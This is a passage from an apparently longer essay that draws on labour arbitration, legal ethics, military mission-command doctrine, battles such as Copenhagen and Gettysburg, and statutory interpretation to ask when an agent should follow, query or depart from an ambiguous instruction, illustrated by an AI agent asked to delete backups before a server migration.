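Shulman's rule is meant for employees who know what the supervisor wants and object to it, not for those who don't know. Cantin explains that to prove insubordination, an employer must generally show that someone with authority gave a clear, precise and unambiguous order and that the employee refused it. The employee must also have understood it to be an order, so a supervisor who asks whether someone would like to do a job has not given one.

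The order need not be formal. In a Canadian case from 1971, a transport department employee refused to go to some islands to do repair work. His supervisor had never directly ordered him to go, but had told him he was chosen. The arbitrator thought this was explicit enough between people who knew each other fairly well.

An employee who says "I don't think the agreement allows this" is objecting and should normally get on with the work. One who asks "Which machine do you mean?" cannot properly start until somebody answers. An employee who thinks it foolish to delete backups just before a migration should say so, then delete them if the manager insists, because the manager has heard the objection and the company will bear the loss if the order was a mistake. But if the employee has found two sets of backups, the manager's insistence does not help, because the employee still doesn't know which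 set to delete.

Employees can disguise an objection as a question. Arbitrators look at conduct as well as words, so silence or a gesture can amount to a refusal. When a Canadian agriculture department employee was too busy to take a measurement in a grain wagon and then forgot about it, the arbitrator treated even this as a form of insubordination.

Raising an objection does not normally suspend the order. But in another Canadian case, an employee's refusal did not count as insubordination because the supervisor had agreed that the matter was still open and had decided to refer the employee's reasons to a superior for a final decision.

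### Who decides what in a lawyer's work

A client hires a lawyer partly for judgement that the client lacks, so the lawyer shouldn't have to wait for orders at every step. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states adopt with variations, divide the decisions between them. Under Rule 1.2, as printed in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), the lawyer must follow the client's decisions about objectives and consult the client, as Rule 1.4 requires, about the means of pursuing them. The lawyer may also do whatever the client has implicitly authorised, which covers most routine letters and filings.

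Some decisions always belong to the client, including whether to settle. In a criminal case, under the Rhode Island Supreme Court's *Rule 1.2*, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury and whether to testify. Testifying looks more like a means than an end, so the rule does not strictly follow its own distinction between means and ends. The official comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2* states that a clear line between the two "sometimes cannot be drawn", and that a lawyer need not use a particular means simply because the client wishes it.

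*McCoy v. Louisiana*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2018, shows how much can depend on which decisions belong to the lawyer and which to the client. Louisiana prosecuted Robert McCoy for killing three members of his estranged wife's family. McCoy insisted he was innocent. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that admitting the killings was McCoy's best chance of avoiding a death sentence. McCoy told him not to, but English told the jury that McCoy had committed the killings. The jury convicted McCoy and sentenced him to death.

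If McCoy's objective was to stay alive, the admission was a means, and English had the expertise to choose it. But McCoy also wanted not to be known as the man who killed his family, and the admission gave that up at the start of the trial. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that maintaining his innocence was an objective and therefore McCoy's decision, and the court ordered a new trial. Justice Alito argued in dissent that English had conceded only one element of the crime, that McCoy killed the victims, while still disputing that he had the intent required for first-degree murder, which makes the admission look much more like a tactical choice.

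The majority's view is more persuasive, because McCoy had said what he wanted and English knew it. But in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), where a lawyer had explained a similar plan to a client who neither agreed nor objected, the Supreme Court held that the lawyer could go ahead without express consent. A lawyer should therefore raise any choice of means that would change what the client ends up with, even if it seems technical. For example, if a client wants a longtime customer to pay a debt, a lawsuit might recover the money but lose the customer, and only the client can judge whether that is worthwhile.

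When a lawyer's client is an organisation, the person giving the instructions is not the client. Model Rule 1.13 applies when the lawyer knows that an officer or employee is breaching a legal duty to the organisation, or breaking the law in a way that others might attribute to it, and substantial injury to the organisation is likely. The lawyer must then normally refer the matter to a higher authority within the organisation, and if necessary to the highest, usually the board. This takes the matter past the person who gave the instruction to someone entitled to speak for the principal. A disagreement with a manager is not enough to require referral.

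### Orders that nobody questions

Most orders at work lead to neither a grievance nor a consultation. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company, explained this in 1938 by arguing that an order has authority only if the subordinate accepts it. He thought each employee has a "zone of indifference", within which orders are acceptable "without conscious questioning of their authority". The zone is wider for people whose job gives them a lot relative to its burdens. A clerk will file letters by date instead of by name without asking why, but may hesitate if the manager tells him to backdate one.

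Herbert Simon built on this idea in 1947 with his "zone of acceptance", within which a subordinate lets the manager's decision guide his own without examining its merits. *The Concept of Authority* uses Simon's version to reconcile Barnard's emphasis on consent with the fact that superiors have the last word. An employee considers whether to obey at the edge of the zone, but inside it he only has to work out how.

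According to *Barnard's Regret*, nearly two decades after his book Barnard came to believe that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority. The article develops this idea by replacing self-interested indifference with "ethical acceptance".

Both zones classify orders by whether the employee is willing to obey them, which is not much help when an order is unclear. For Barnard, an order has authority only if the employee understands it, believes it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and his own interests, and is able to carry it out. But an ambiguous order can fall inside the zone on one reading and outside it on another. It might mean deleting last year's files, which is routine, or deleting the only recent copy of a working server, which many employees would query. The employee has to settle what the order means before he can tell whether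 he would question it, and someone used to carrying out routine orders without question may never notice that this one has two meanings.

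## When may a soldier depart from an order?

An officer in battle, unlike most employees, may have lost contact with whoever gave the order, and the enemy may have moved since the order was given. Armies have therefore had to decide when a subordinate may depart from an order, what limits still apply to him and when he must report. Their rules cover lawful orders that no longer fit the situation. A soldier must refuse a plainly unlawful order whether or not it fits the situation.

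### From Prussia to the US Army

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the approach to reforms that Prussia began after losing to Napoleon at Jena. The reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and could react sooner. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan held with any certainty after the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted senior commanders to set the objective and each unit's mission, and to leave the tactical details to subordinates. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* (Payne, 2019) quotes his advice to "order no more than is absolutely necessary" and to make orders shorter and more general the higher the rank of the command issuing them.

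The German army wrote this approach, called *Auftragstaktik* or mission tactics, into its regulations in 1888. Officers had to act on what they could see, even if this meant departing from earlier instructions, as long as they served their superior's purpose. The US Army's 1905 regulations similarly told officers to avoid giving detailed instructions if an order would take a long time to arrive or if its author could not foresee the circumstances. Slow communication justified discretion here, as it did for the sugar agents in Mauritius.

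Faster communication has not settled when a soldier may depart from an order, because a radio that lets a subordinate ask for guidance also lets a general interfere. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) studies US operations and doctrine from 1989 to 1993 and treats new technologies as both helping and hindering subordinates' discretion. It suggests that the Army's 1993 operations manual was partly a correction in favour of discretion.

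The Army now calls its approach mission command. Its 2019 manual, ADP 6-0, still appears to be the latest edition. The time to ask may be shrinking, though. In the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, writes that constant observation and deadlier weapons "compress decision time".

### Stating the purpose

A mission order tells a subordinate who must do what, when, where and why, and lets him decide how. It includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants when it ends. The intent may also list a few key tasks for the whole force. Commanders write the intent themselves and keep it short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

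Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to William Sherman is the manual's main American example. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, get as far as he could into enemy territory and damage the enemy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but wanted to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman sent one within days and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant had not spelled this out, so he could tell from the reply that Sherman understood the purpose of the attack.

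An agent can resolve an ambiguous instruction without asking if it knows the instruction's purpose. Suppose the principal had taken a few more seconds to explain the purpose and written, "Delete the old backups tonight. The migration needs the space, and if it fails we must be able to go back to the old server." An agent that found one set of backups from last year and one recent set could delete last year's and keep the recent set, which would be needed to go back to the old server. If deleting last year's set did not free enough space, the agent would have to ask, because it could not both make room for the migration and keep the recent backups.

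### When the plan no longer fits

The Army calls the permission to depart from an order disciplined initiative. A subordinate follows the order and the plan until he realises that they no longer suit the situation. The enemy may have done something unforeseen, a new or more serious threat may have appeared, or the subordinate may have found an opportunity with a better chance of success than the original plan. He then changes his actions to achieve what the commander wanted. According to the manual, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to do this.

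A subordinate must stay within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. He may abandon a route or a method, and sometimes the task itself, but he may not pursue a different result because he thinks it is better. He must also consider whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. Even a good plan for taking a hill may do harm if the neighbouring unit is about to shell it.

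Whether a soldier should report before or after acting depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, he tells his commander what has changed and what he recommends, so that the commander can consider the effect on other units. If he cannot reach the commander, or would lose an opportunity by trying, he must act and report when he can. If he is unsure whether to call first or seize the opportunity, he should act, provided he can stay within the commander's intent. This is more permissive than the civil law on emergencies, which requires an agent to show that it could not get instructions in time.

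The preference for action reflects a judgement that delay is likely to do more harm than a mistake. The Army's 1941 operations manual warned that inaction and neglected opportunities would bring "more severe censure than an error of judgment". That may be sensible in combat, where an enemy can exploit every minute of delay. It is a poor guide for someone about to delete files, when waiting an hour might do very little harm and a mistake might be permanent. The doctrine sets a low threshold for acting because it was written for combat, so anyone borrowing it needs to check that delay would be as harmful in their own situation.

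In less urgent cases, subordinates tell the commander what they intend to do, then do it unless he forbids it. This falls between acting alone and escalation in the strict sense, because the commander can object but his silence counts as permission. It works only if he is listening and has time to reply. An agent that announces a deletion and carries it out a second later has given its principal no real chance to stop it.

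### Settling in advance what goes back up

A commander can say before the operation starts which decisions he wants to make himself. Subordinates then don't have to work out, under pressure, whether a problem is important enough to raise. The table describes the main devices for doing this and applies each to the server migration.

| Device | How it works | For the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Critical information requirement | The commander lists the facts he must hear about at once because a decision of his depends on them. | "Tell me if it looks like running past 6 am." |
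| Decision point | The plan marks a time or place at which the commander expects to choose between courses of action. | "Before customers move to the new server, I will decide whether to go ahead." |
| Reserved decision | The commander keeps a decision for himself and does not delegate it. | "Only I can approve deleting customer data." |
| Control measure | A boundary, route, timetable or standing procedure limits where and how a unit may act. | "Do what you need to on this disk, but leave the finance server alone." |

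A commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) cover both the enemy and the commander's own forces. The commander issues them in a plan or order and changes them as the operation develops. The list has to be short. The U.S. Army manual warns that commanders who demand complete information overload their subordinates, and that people who have to worry over every detail rarely want to use their initiative.

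Because no list can include everything, the doctrine adds a category called exceptional information, which is vital news that the commander would have put on the list if he had foreseen it. Subordinates must report it immediately, and if they are unsure whether something qualifies, "it is better to report". A subordinate can often follow both this rule and the advice to act when in doubt, because reporting takes only a radio call. If he waits for a reply, he may miss the opportunity.

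The boundary is the most important control measure. A commander may operate as he likes inside his own area unless the order says otherwise, but he must coordinate to cross into someone else's. Boundaries are useful because a subordinate can usually tell which side of a river he is on, even if he misjudges what his general wants.

The right amount of control varies even within one campaign. In May 1940 German armoured columns had to pass through the Ardennes forest on a few roads, following a complicated timetable. Some subordinate commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and did not keep their columns in order. General von Kleist blamed the resulting problems mainly on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. Days later, when the same force reached the river Meuse, he needed officers who would cross as quickly as possible without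 waiting for instructions. Independent decisions were more harmful on the roads because a driver who leaves his place in a column affects everyone behind him, whereas a company that finds an undefended river crossing and uses it mostly helps the rest of the force.

Too little control can be just as damaging. Moshe Dayan, who led the Israeli army in the Sinai campaign of 1956, gave his brigade commanders little more than an objective and a direction. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later thought he had relied too heavily on improvisation.

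### How well do subordinates infer intent?

Disciplined initiative depends on the subordinate understanding what the commander wants. If he has misunderstood, he may depart from the plan in good faith and do something the commander never intended. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested how often this happens in an experiment he published in 2000.

Four active-duty battalions took part: two armoured, one of mechanised infantry and one of ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief him on them. They thought the exercise was simply practice in writing orders.

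Shattuck's team then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its task but could still help achieve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide a decision in both situations. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do, and they separately said what they would do. He then judged whether their answers matched his own.

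Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 answers. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53%. In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by coincidence. Three others differed substantially from the battalion commander's own answer, but he accepted them because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, the match rate falls to 11 out of 32, or 34%.

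The company commanders who matched had usually worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, consulted the intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who did not match generally ignored the statement. Some stuck to the original task even when events nearby threatened the whole operation, and others would not act without more information. In a few cases the two officers disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. The time they had spent working together ranged from one week to 21 months and made no obvious difference.

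The sample is small. Even if all 32 answers were independent, a result of 53% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%, and two answers from the same officer are not independent. The experiment measured agreement, not success, so a company commander who disagreed with his superior might have had the better idea. Still, these were trained officers who had a written statement of purpose and a week to prepare, and they were not under fire. If they misjudged their commander's wishes about half the time, an agent with only a one-line instruction should be wary of trusting its own inference, even when it is confident.

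The results also suggest that a subordinate can brief his commander on a plan, and show that he understands it, without revealing what he would do if it failed. The battalion commanders accepted several answers that differed from their own, so a superior's approval can also hide a misunderstanding. Shattuck recommended that units repeat his exercise as training. A third officer would write three to five situation reports, film the commander and his subordinates reasoning through them separately, and then go over the differences with them. This tests how people would depart from a plan before they have to. Researchers could put similar questions to AI agents and their users.

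### Nelson at Copenhagen

A battle's outcome is a poor test of whether an officer was right to take a risk. An article on War on the Rocks contrasts two gambles by the same American commander in the Korean War. One destroyed the invading North Korean army, and the other ended in the longest retreat in American military history. Horatio Nelson and Daniel Sickles both departed from their superiors' instructions, and both were on the winning side. It is fairer to compare what each man knew at the time and whether he could have asked his superiors.

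On 2 April 1801 Nelson attacked the Danish ships and batteries defending Copenhagen with part of a British fleet. His superior, Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, was a few miles to the north with the rest, struggling against the wind. Three of Nelson's ships had run aground, and Parker could see distress signals but little of the fighting. After about three hours Parker raised the signal to discontinue the action. Nelson told his signal officer to acknowledge it, kept his own signal for close action flying, and fought on.

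Nelson could see the battle much better than Parker could. He also knew that withdrawing meant taking damaged ships through a shallow channel past a fort that was still firing. Flags could carry only a limited set of messages, and fetching an answer by boat would have taken too long. Nelson had good reason to think that Parker wanted to beat the Danish fleet and had called off the attack only because he thought it was failing.

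Nelson's decision to disregard Parker's signal still did harm. Captain Edward Riou saw the signal and withdrew his frigates, and Danish fire killed him as his ship turned away. When several people can see an order and only one of them disregards it, the others may act on it at a dangerous moment. Nelson also acknowledged the signal without telling Parker what he meant to do.

Historians disagree about whether Nelson disobeyed at all. Parker's chaplain later said that the admirals had agreed beforehand that such a signal would leave the choice to Nelson. If so, he was using discretion that Parker had given him. Others doubt this, and Riou evidently took the signal as an order. Some also doubt the story that Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye, which appeared in print only years later. I think his decision was defensible even if the signal was an order and the telescope story is false,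 because he was better informed than Parker, he could not ask in time, and obeying might have been more dangerous than continuing.

### Sickles at Gettysburg

Sickles commanded a corps of about 10,000 men on the Union left at Gettysburg. On 2 July 1863, the second day of the battle, his commander, George Meade, wanted him to continue the line along Cemetery Ridge towards a hill called Little Round Top. Sickles thought his stretch of the ridge was too low and preferred the higher ground around a peach orchard more than half a mile in front of it. His concern had some basis, because two months earlier, at Chancellorsville, he had given up high ground on orders and seen Confederate artillery use it against Union troops.

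Late that morning Sickles went to headquarters and asked whether he could place his corps as he thought best. By Meade's account, he told Sickles he could, within the limits of the general instructions he had given him. Meade sent his artillery chief, Henry Hunt, to look at the ground. Hunt saw some advantages in the forward position but would not authorise the move. Around noon a reconnaissance party found Confederates in the woods ahead. In mid-afternoon Sickles moved the whole corps forward anyway, which opened a gap beside the neighbouring corps and left Little Round Top uncovered.

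The Confederates in the woods were important news and a good reason for Sickles to ask Meade again. Headquarters was a short ride away, and he had at least two hours. He had also just heard a senior officer decline to approve the move. Even if the orchard was the stronger position for his own corps, Meade was arranging the whole line, and Sickles couldn't know how his advance would affect the rest of it. He should have stayed where he was until Meade answered.

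Sickles maintained for the rest of his life that his orders had been vague and that his advance had saved the battle by breaking up the Confederate attack. Historians still argue over both claims. Some think Meade, worried about his other flank, paid too little attention to Sickles's repeated requests for guidance. Many believe the advance wasted lives and forced Meade to rush in reinforcements. In his report, Meade attributed the move to a misunderstanding of his instructions. If so, Sickles misinterpreted his orders rather than deliberately departing from them, but that is hard to reconcile with Hunt's refusal only hours earlier.

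### Preaching initiative and punishing it

A subordinate who has read the doctrine may still wonder what will happen to his career if he uses his initiative and gets it wrong. *What's Really Wrong with Mission Command* (Suthoff, 2019) argues that the Army has trouble standing behind people who take acceptable risks. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, made a similar argument on War Room in 2019 after analysing 52 student papers from the Army War College. They write that when something goes wrong, the Army tends to create a checklist and require more people's approval next time. They think this may be because leaders fear that a subordinate's failure will damage their own careers.

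Army leaders have admitted much of this. In a 2019 U.S. Army news article, General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said, "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it". General Stephen Townsend, who ran the Army's training command, said that many soldiers found the idea confusing or insincere. In *How changes to mission command will mean soldiers taking risks* (Army Times, 2019), he said there was too much direction from the top and emphasis on compliance, especially in small-unit training and at home bases.

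The Army replied by rewriting the doctrine. In the 2019 edition, it separated mission command from command and control in general, because using one term for several things had confused people. It also added competence to the principles and told commanders to accept subordinates' good-faith mistakes in training so that they would learn to act on their own. Townsend also wanted units to practise the approach in their daily work. In *Mission Command*, Alexander (2020) points out that repeated revisions had also contributed to the confusion. Orsi and Mundell doubted that a better manual could fix a lack of trust.

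Some of the complaints may go too far, because tight control is not always hypocrisy. The War on the Rocks article quotes Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi's view that mission command is one possible answer to the problem of control "and not always the right one". Most of the evidence is also officers' opinions and student papers, which show that many soldiers distrust the promise of support but are weaker evidence of how often the Army punishes honest mistakes.

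Fear of blame does not necessarily make people ask more questions. Payne retells a story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by asking whether everyone understood the mission. They all said yes, but as soon as he left the room, they began asking one another what he had meant.

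## When do courts interpret a law by its purpose, and when do they refer it back?

In 1839 Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born scholar teaching in South Carolina, described a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". The servant understands her at once, but only because he fills in eight things, by Lieber's count, that she left out. He should go soon, or the next day if it is already evening. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the cuts the household normally uses for soup, choose the best he can get at a fair price, and go to the usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should return the change and bring the meat home for the family, without adding anything harmful to it.

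The housekeeper could have spelled out all eight, but each would have raised new questions, such as what counts as a fair price. Lieber concluded that speakers must always leave part of their meaning to the listener's common sense. A later editor of his book added an example of an attempt to spell everything out. In 1838 a boiler explosion on a Thames steamer killed a fireman, and the coroner's jury described the boiler, the scalding water and the half bushel of burning cinders in great detail. But the court found the document fatally defective because it did not state when the explosion happened or when the man died.

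Lieber distinguished interpretation, which finds the intended sense of words, from construction, which draws conclusions that lie beyond the words but follow from their spirit. A servant sent to buy beef who picks the usual butcher is interpreting his order. If he finds that all the beef has spoiled and brings home fish, he has gone beyond the order's words and reinterpreted it.

When a statute does not clearly cover a case, judges are like a servant with an unclear order, except that they cannot easily ask what was meant. A legislature has hundreds of members, may have passed the law a century ago, and can normally answer only by passing another one. Most legal systems therefore expect judges to resolve the doubt themselves, though a few have required them to refer the question to the legislature.

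### Reading a law for its purpose

English judges set out the classic method in *Heydon's Case* in 1584. An Act of Parliament had cancelled certain leases that religious houses granted shortly before Henry VIII dissolved them, if someone else already held an "estate or interest" in the land. A college in Devon had leased land to Heydon while a father and son still held it by copyhold, a customary form of tenancy. To decide whether copyhold counted, the judges considered what the law had been before the Act, what mischief that law had failed to prevent, what remedy Parliament had chosen, and why. A court should then read the Act to "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy". They held that copyhold did count, so Heydon lost his lease.

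The best-known modern argument about purpose concerns a hypothetical rule forbidding vehicles in a park, which the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1958. The rule plainly covers a car, which falls within the core meaning of "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where a judge must decide on grounds other than the word's meaning.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that even a rule's core meaning depends on its purpose. Suppose local patriots want to mount a military truck, in working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the rule forbids it without knowing what the rule is for. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger whose train is late nods off upright on a bench at three in the morning. Another man has settled down with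 a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, though he is not the kind of person it was meant for.

Hart later accepted some of this, writing in 1983 that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that its words leave open, and can show that a word has a special meaning in that rule. An agent who consults an instruction's purpose only when the words are doubtful will miss cases like the memorial truck. Always consulting the purpose will help the agent notice more gaps, but will also give it more excuses to depart from what the principal said.

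The US Supreme Court looked beyond a statute's wording in *Holy Trinity Church v United States* in 1892. An 1885 Act forbade anyone to help a foreigner come to the country under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Holy Trinity, a church in New York, had hired an English clergyman as its rector, and the government sued for the penalty. Justice David Brewer conceded that the contract fell within the Act's words. But he wrote that something may be "within the letter of the statute and yet not within the statute", and a unanimous court found for the church. He relied on the Act's title, on the cheap manual labour that employers had been importing when Congress passed it, and on a long survey of the country's religious history. He also cited a report in which a Senate committee explained that it would have preferred the phrase "manual labor", but had left the bill unchanged because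 it expected courts to read it that way and wanted it passed before the session ended.

Aharon Barak, president of Israel's Supreme Court from 1995 to 2006, developed a much fuller theory. On his account, the judge first works out the range of meanings the words can bear, then identifies the law's purpose, which has two parts. The subjective purpose is what the lawmakers actually wanted, and the objective purpose is what reasonable lawmakers would want from such a law, given the legal system's basic values. Finally, the judge chooses the meaning within that range that best serves the purpose as a whole. If the two parts conflict, the judge has some discretion over how to weigh them.

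How much the author's actual wishes matter depends on the kind of document. They matter most in a will and much less in a constitution, which has to govern people born long after its authors died. Instructions to an agent are closer to a will, because they come from a particular principal whose wishes the agent is supposed to carry out.

Barak's first step also limits the judge to meanings the words can bear. Brewer could have stayed within that limit and reached the same result by reading "labor or service" as manual work, which the phrase can just about support. Because he conceded that the words covered the rector and then set them aside, his decision looks more like reinterpretation.

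### The textualist objection

Textualists hold that judges should apply the meaning a reasonable reader would have found in the enacted words, even when another result would serve the law's purpose better. They read those words in context. In a 1993 case, the Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had tried to trade a gun for cocaine, because he had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Justice Antonin Scalia, the most prominent textualist, dissented, arguing that using a gun ordinarily means using it as a weapon. Similarly, he wrote, someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's cane in the hall.

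Scalia objected that a judge who departs from a law's ordinary meaning has to choose among its purposes, because a law usually has several and they conflict. The park rule might be meant to keep the park quiet, protect children or save the grass. A bicycle wouldn't disturb the quiet, but it could hurt a child and would be bad for the grass. The judge can also describe a single purpose more or less broadly, as Cheryl could when she took her shot against the coach's instruction. And no legislature wants its purpose pursued without limit. A city that cared only about safety in the park would also ban tree climbing.

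John Manning, a Harvard law professor, has developed the argument about compromise. Suppose half a council wants to ban everything on wheels from the park and the other half wants no ban. They agree to ban "motor vehicles". A judge who extends the ban to bicycles, because the council was obviously worried about collisions, gives one side what it failed to get in the negotiations. In the United States, a bill normally has to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature, so a minority can often insist on limits in exchange for its support. The final wording may look clumsy or incomplete because the coalition would not agree to more. Courts can rarely tell such a bargain from an oversight, because legislators don't write down most of their bargains. Manning concludes that judges should enforce the wording, including its odd limits.

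A judge who has to guess at a law's purpose may substitute his own. Scalia argued in 1997 that judges who look for what the legislature must have meant tend to ask instead what a wise and intelligent person should have meant, and conclude that such a person would have agreed with them. Committee reports and speeches do little to prevent this, because a long debate usually contains something to support either side.

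*Holy Trinity* was one of Scalia's main examples, and the Act's text and history give him some support. The Act made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants. If "labor or service" covered only manual work, most of those exceptions would have been unnecessary. The Senate committee's explanation is also weaker than Brewer made it seem. The bill did not pass before the session ended, so the Senate had time to add the word "manual" when it took the bill up again, but it didn't.

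### The purposivist reply

Purposivists answer that textualism also leaves judges much freedom. A judge can choose among dictionaries, broad and narrow senses of a word, and rules of thumb about grammar. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether a ban on discrimination "because of" sex protected gay and transgender employees. The majority said it did and the dissenters said it did not, though both claimed to follow the text's ordinary meaning. A judge who wants a particular result may find it easier to conceal that motive by citing a dictionary than by citing the law's purpose, which others can check against the record.

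They also think the argument from compromise is weaker than it seems. A purposivist judge can respect a bargain when there is evidence of one, because the limits of a law are part of what legislators wanted. Without such evidence, treating every gap as a deliberate concession is also a guess. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who taught an influential course on the subject at Harvard in the 1950s, told judges to presume that legislators are reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes, unless the contrary clearly appears.

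Congress may expect courts to read its laws this way. In a study published in 2013, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman questioned 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. Many said they seldom used dictionaries and regarded committee reports and similar material as an important guide to what a law means. Courts that read only the text of a statute, however carefully, may therefore misread drafters who expected their readers to know the background.

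The disagreement led to opposite answers in *King v. Burwell* (2015). The Affordable Care Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance on an exchange "established by the State". Many states refused to set one up, so the federal government ran exchanges for them. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that customers of the federal exchanges could also get the credits. He reasoned that without them the insurance markets in those states might collapse, and Congress had passed the Act to improve those markets. Scalia dissented, arguing that the federal government is not a state and that Congress might have withheld the credits to press states into setting up exchanges.

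Manning's argument about compromise is strong for legislatures but much weaker for an ordinary principal. Someone who tells an agent to delete "the old backups" usually hasn't negotiated the phrase with anyone, so there's no bargain to upset. But if two departments agreed on an instruction after a long argument, an agent should hesitate to depart from its wording. Scalia's worry that interpreters read their own preferences into a purpose applies to any agent, whoever wrote the instruction.

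### Absurd results and drafting slips

Many judges on both sides will depart from a law's words if following them would produce an absurd result. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a Kentucky sheriff arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder, and prosecutors charged the sheriff with obstructing the mail. The Supreme Court threw out the charge. It cited an old law of Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there. It also cited a medieval English law against breaking out of prison, which did not apply to a prisoner who escaped because the prison was on fire.

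Scalia accepted a narrower form of this ground. In *Green v. Bock Laundry Machine Co.* (1989), a prisoner on work release lost an arm in a car wash machine and sued the manufacturer, whose lawyers told the jury about his convictions. A rule of evidence let judges exclude such convictions if they would unfairly harm "the defendant". Read literally in a civil case, the rule protected the manufacturer but not the prisoner. Scalia agreed that Congress could not have meant that. He joined in reading "defendant" as a criminal defendant, which he thought departed least from the text.

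Manning would abandon the absurdity doctrine. He argues that an odd result may come from a legislative compromise, and that reading a law in its ordinary context already resolves cases like the surgeon's. The doctrine is easy to stretch, because judges can call a result absurd when they would merely have chosen a different one.

Courts apply a stricter test to drafting mistakes, because correcting one means openly changing the text. Lord Nicholls set out the test in *Inco Europe Ltd v First Choice Distribution* (2000), after an amendment had apparently abolished a right of appeal by accident. Before correcting a statute, he said, a court must be "abundantly sure" of three things: what the provision was meant to do, that Parliament failed to achieve it by mistake, and what Parliament would in substance have enacted had it noticed. Even then, the court may have to refuse if the change is too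 great. The House of Lords found the test met and restored the right of appeal.

The last of his conditions is the most useful for agents, because an agent can often tell that an instruction contains a mistake without knowing what the principal meant. If a principal asks for a payment of £10,000 on an invoice for £1,000, the agent can be confident that something is wrong, but it should ask, because the instruction might contain a slip or there might be a second invoice the agent hasn't seen. If two letters in an email address are swapped and only one similar address exists, the agent can reasonably correct the slip.

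Courts have disagreed about whether to correct even a mistake that looks obvious. In 2005 Congress allowed parties to seek permission for certain appeals if they applied "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this set a waiting period and no deadline, the reverse of how appeals usually work. Two federal appeals courts read "less" as "more". A third, in an opinion by Judge Frank Easterbrook, refused to replace a word with its opposite. Congress fixed the wording in 2009. In the first two courts, a litigant who trusted the printed law could have missed the chance to appeal, so correcting an obvious mistake can still hurt someone who relied on the text.

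### When French judges had to ask

The French revolutionaries distrusted judges because the old royal courts had obstructed reform and issued general rules of their own. The National Assembly wanted only elected representatives to make law, so a law of August 1790 required judges to consult the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. A law passed that autumn created the Tribunal de cassation, a court to quash judgments that broke the law. If the Tribunal quashed two judgments in a case and a third court still decided the same way, the legislature had to declare what the law meant.

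The first procedure worked badly. Judges could refer a question whenever they thought fit, and many referred questions they could have resolved themselves. Referral had no downside for a judge and spared him the blame for a wrong answer, which was attractive during the Terror. But the litigants' cases stopped until an assembly occupied with war and revolution found time to reply. The procedure was meant to keep judges from making law, but when the assembly replied, politicians were in effect judging a dispute between two known people under a rule they announced after the event.

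Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of Napoleon's Civil Code, argued in 1801 that no code could foresee everything and that judges had to fill the gaps. Article 4 of the Code, whose original text appears in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024), made that an obligation. A judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denying justice. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. A judge must therefore fill the gap for the parties before him, but his answer does not formally bind anyone else. The compulsory reference after repeated disagreement did not end for good until 1837, when a new law gave the last word to the Cour de cassation, the Tribunal's successor.

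France went from letting judges refer questions to the legislature whenever they liked to forbidding them to refuse to decide a case. The later rule is tolerable because a losing party can usually appeal and the legislature can change the law for future cases, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong files has no similar safeguard.

Bavaria tried something in between when it introduced a new penal code in 1813. The king banned commentaries on the code, told judges to rely on the government's official notes, and ordered the courts to collect any doubtful points and send them in at the end of the first year. Judges could decide each case and report the difficulty later. The reports gave the drafters a list of things to fix, but they didn't help a defendant whose judge had already misread the code.

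### When European courts must ask

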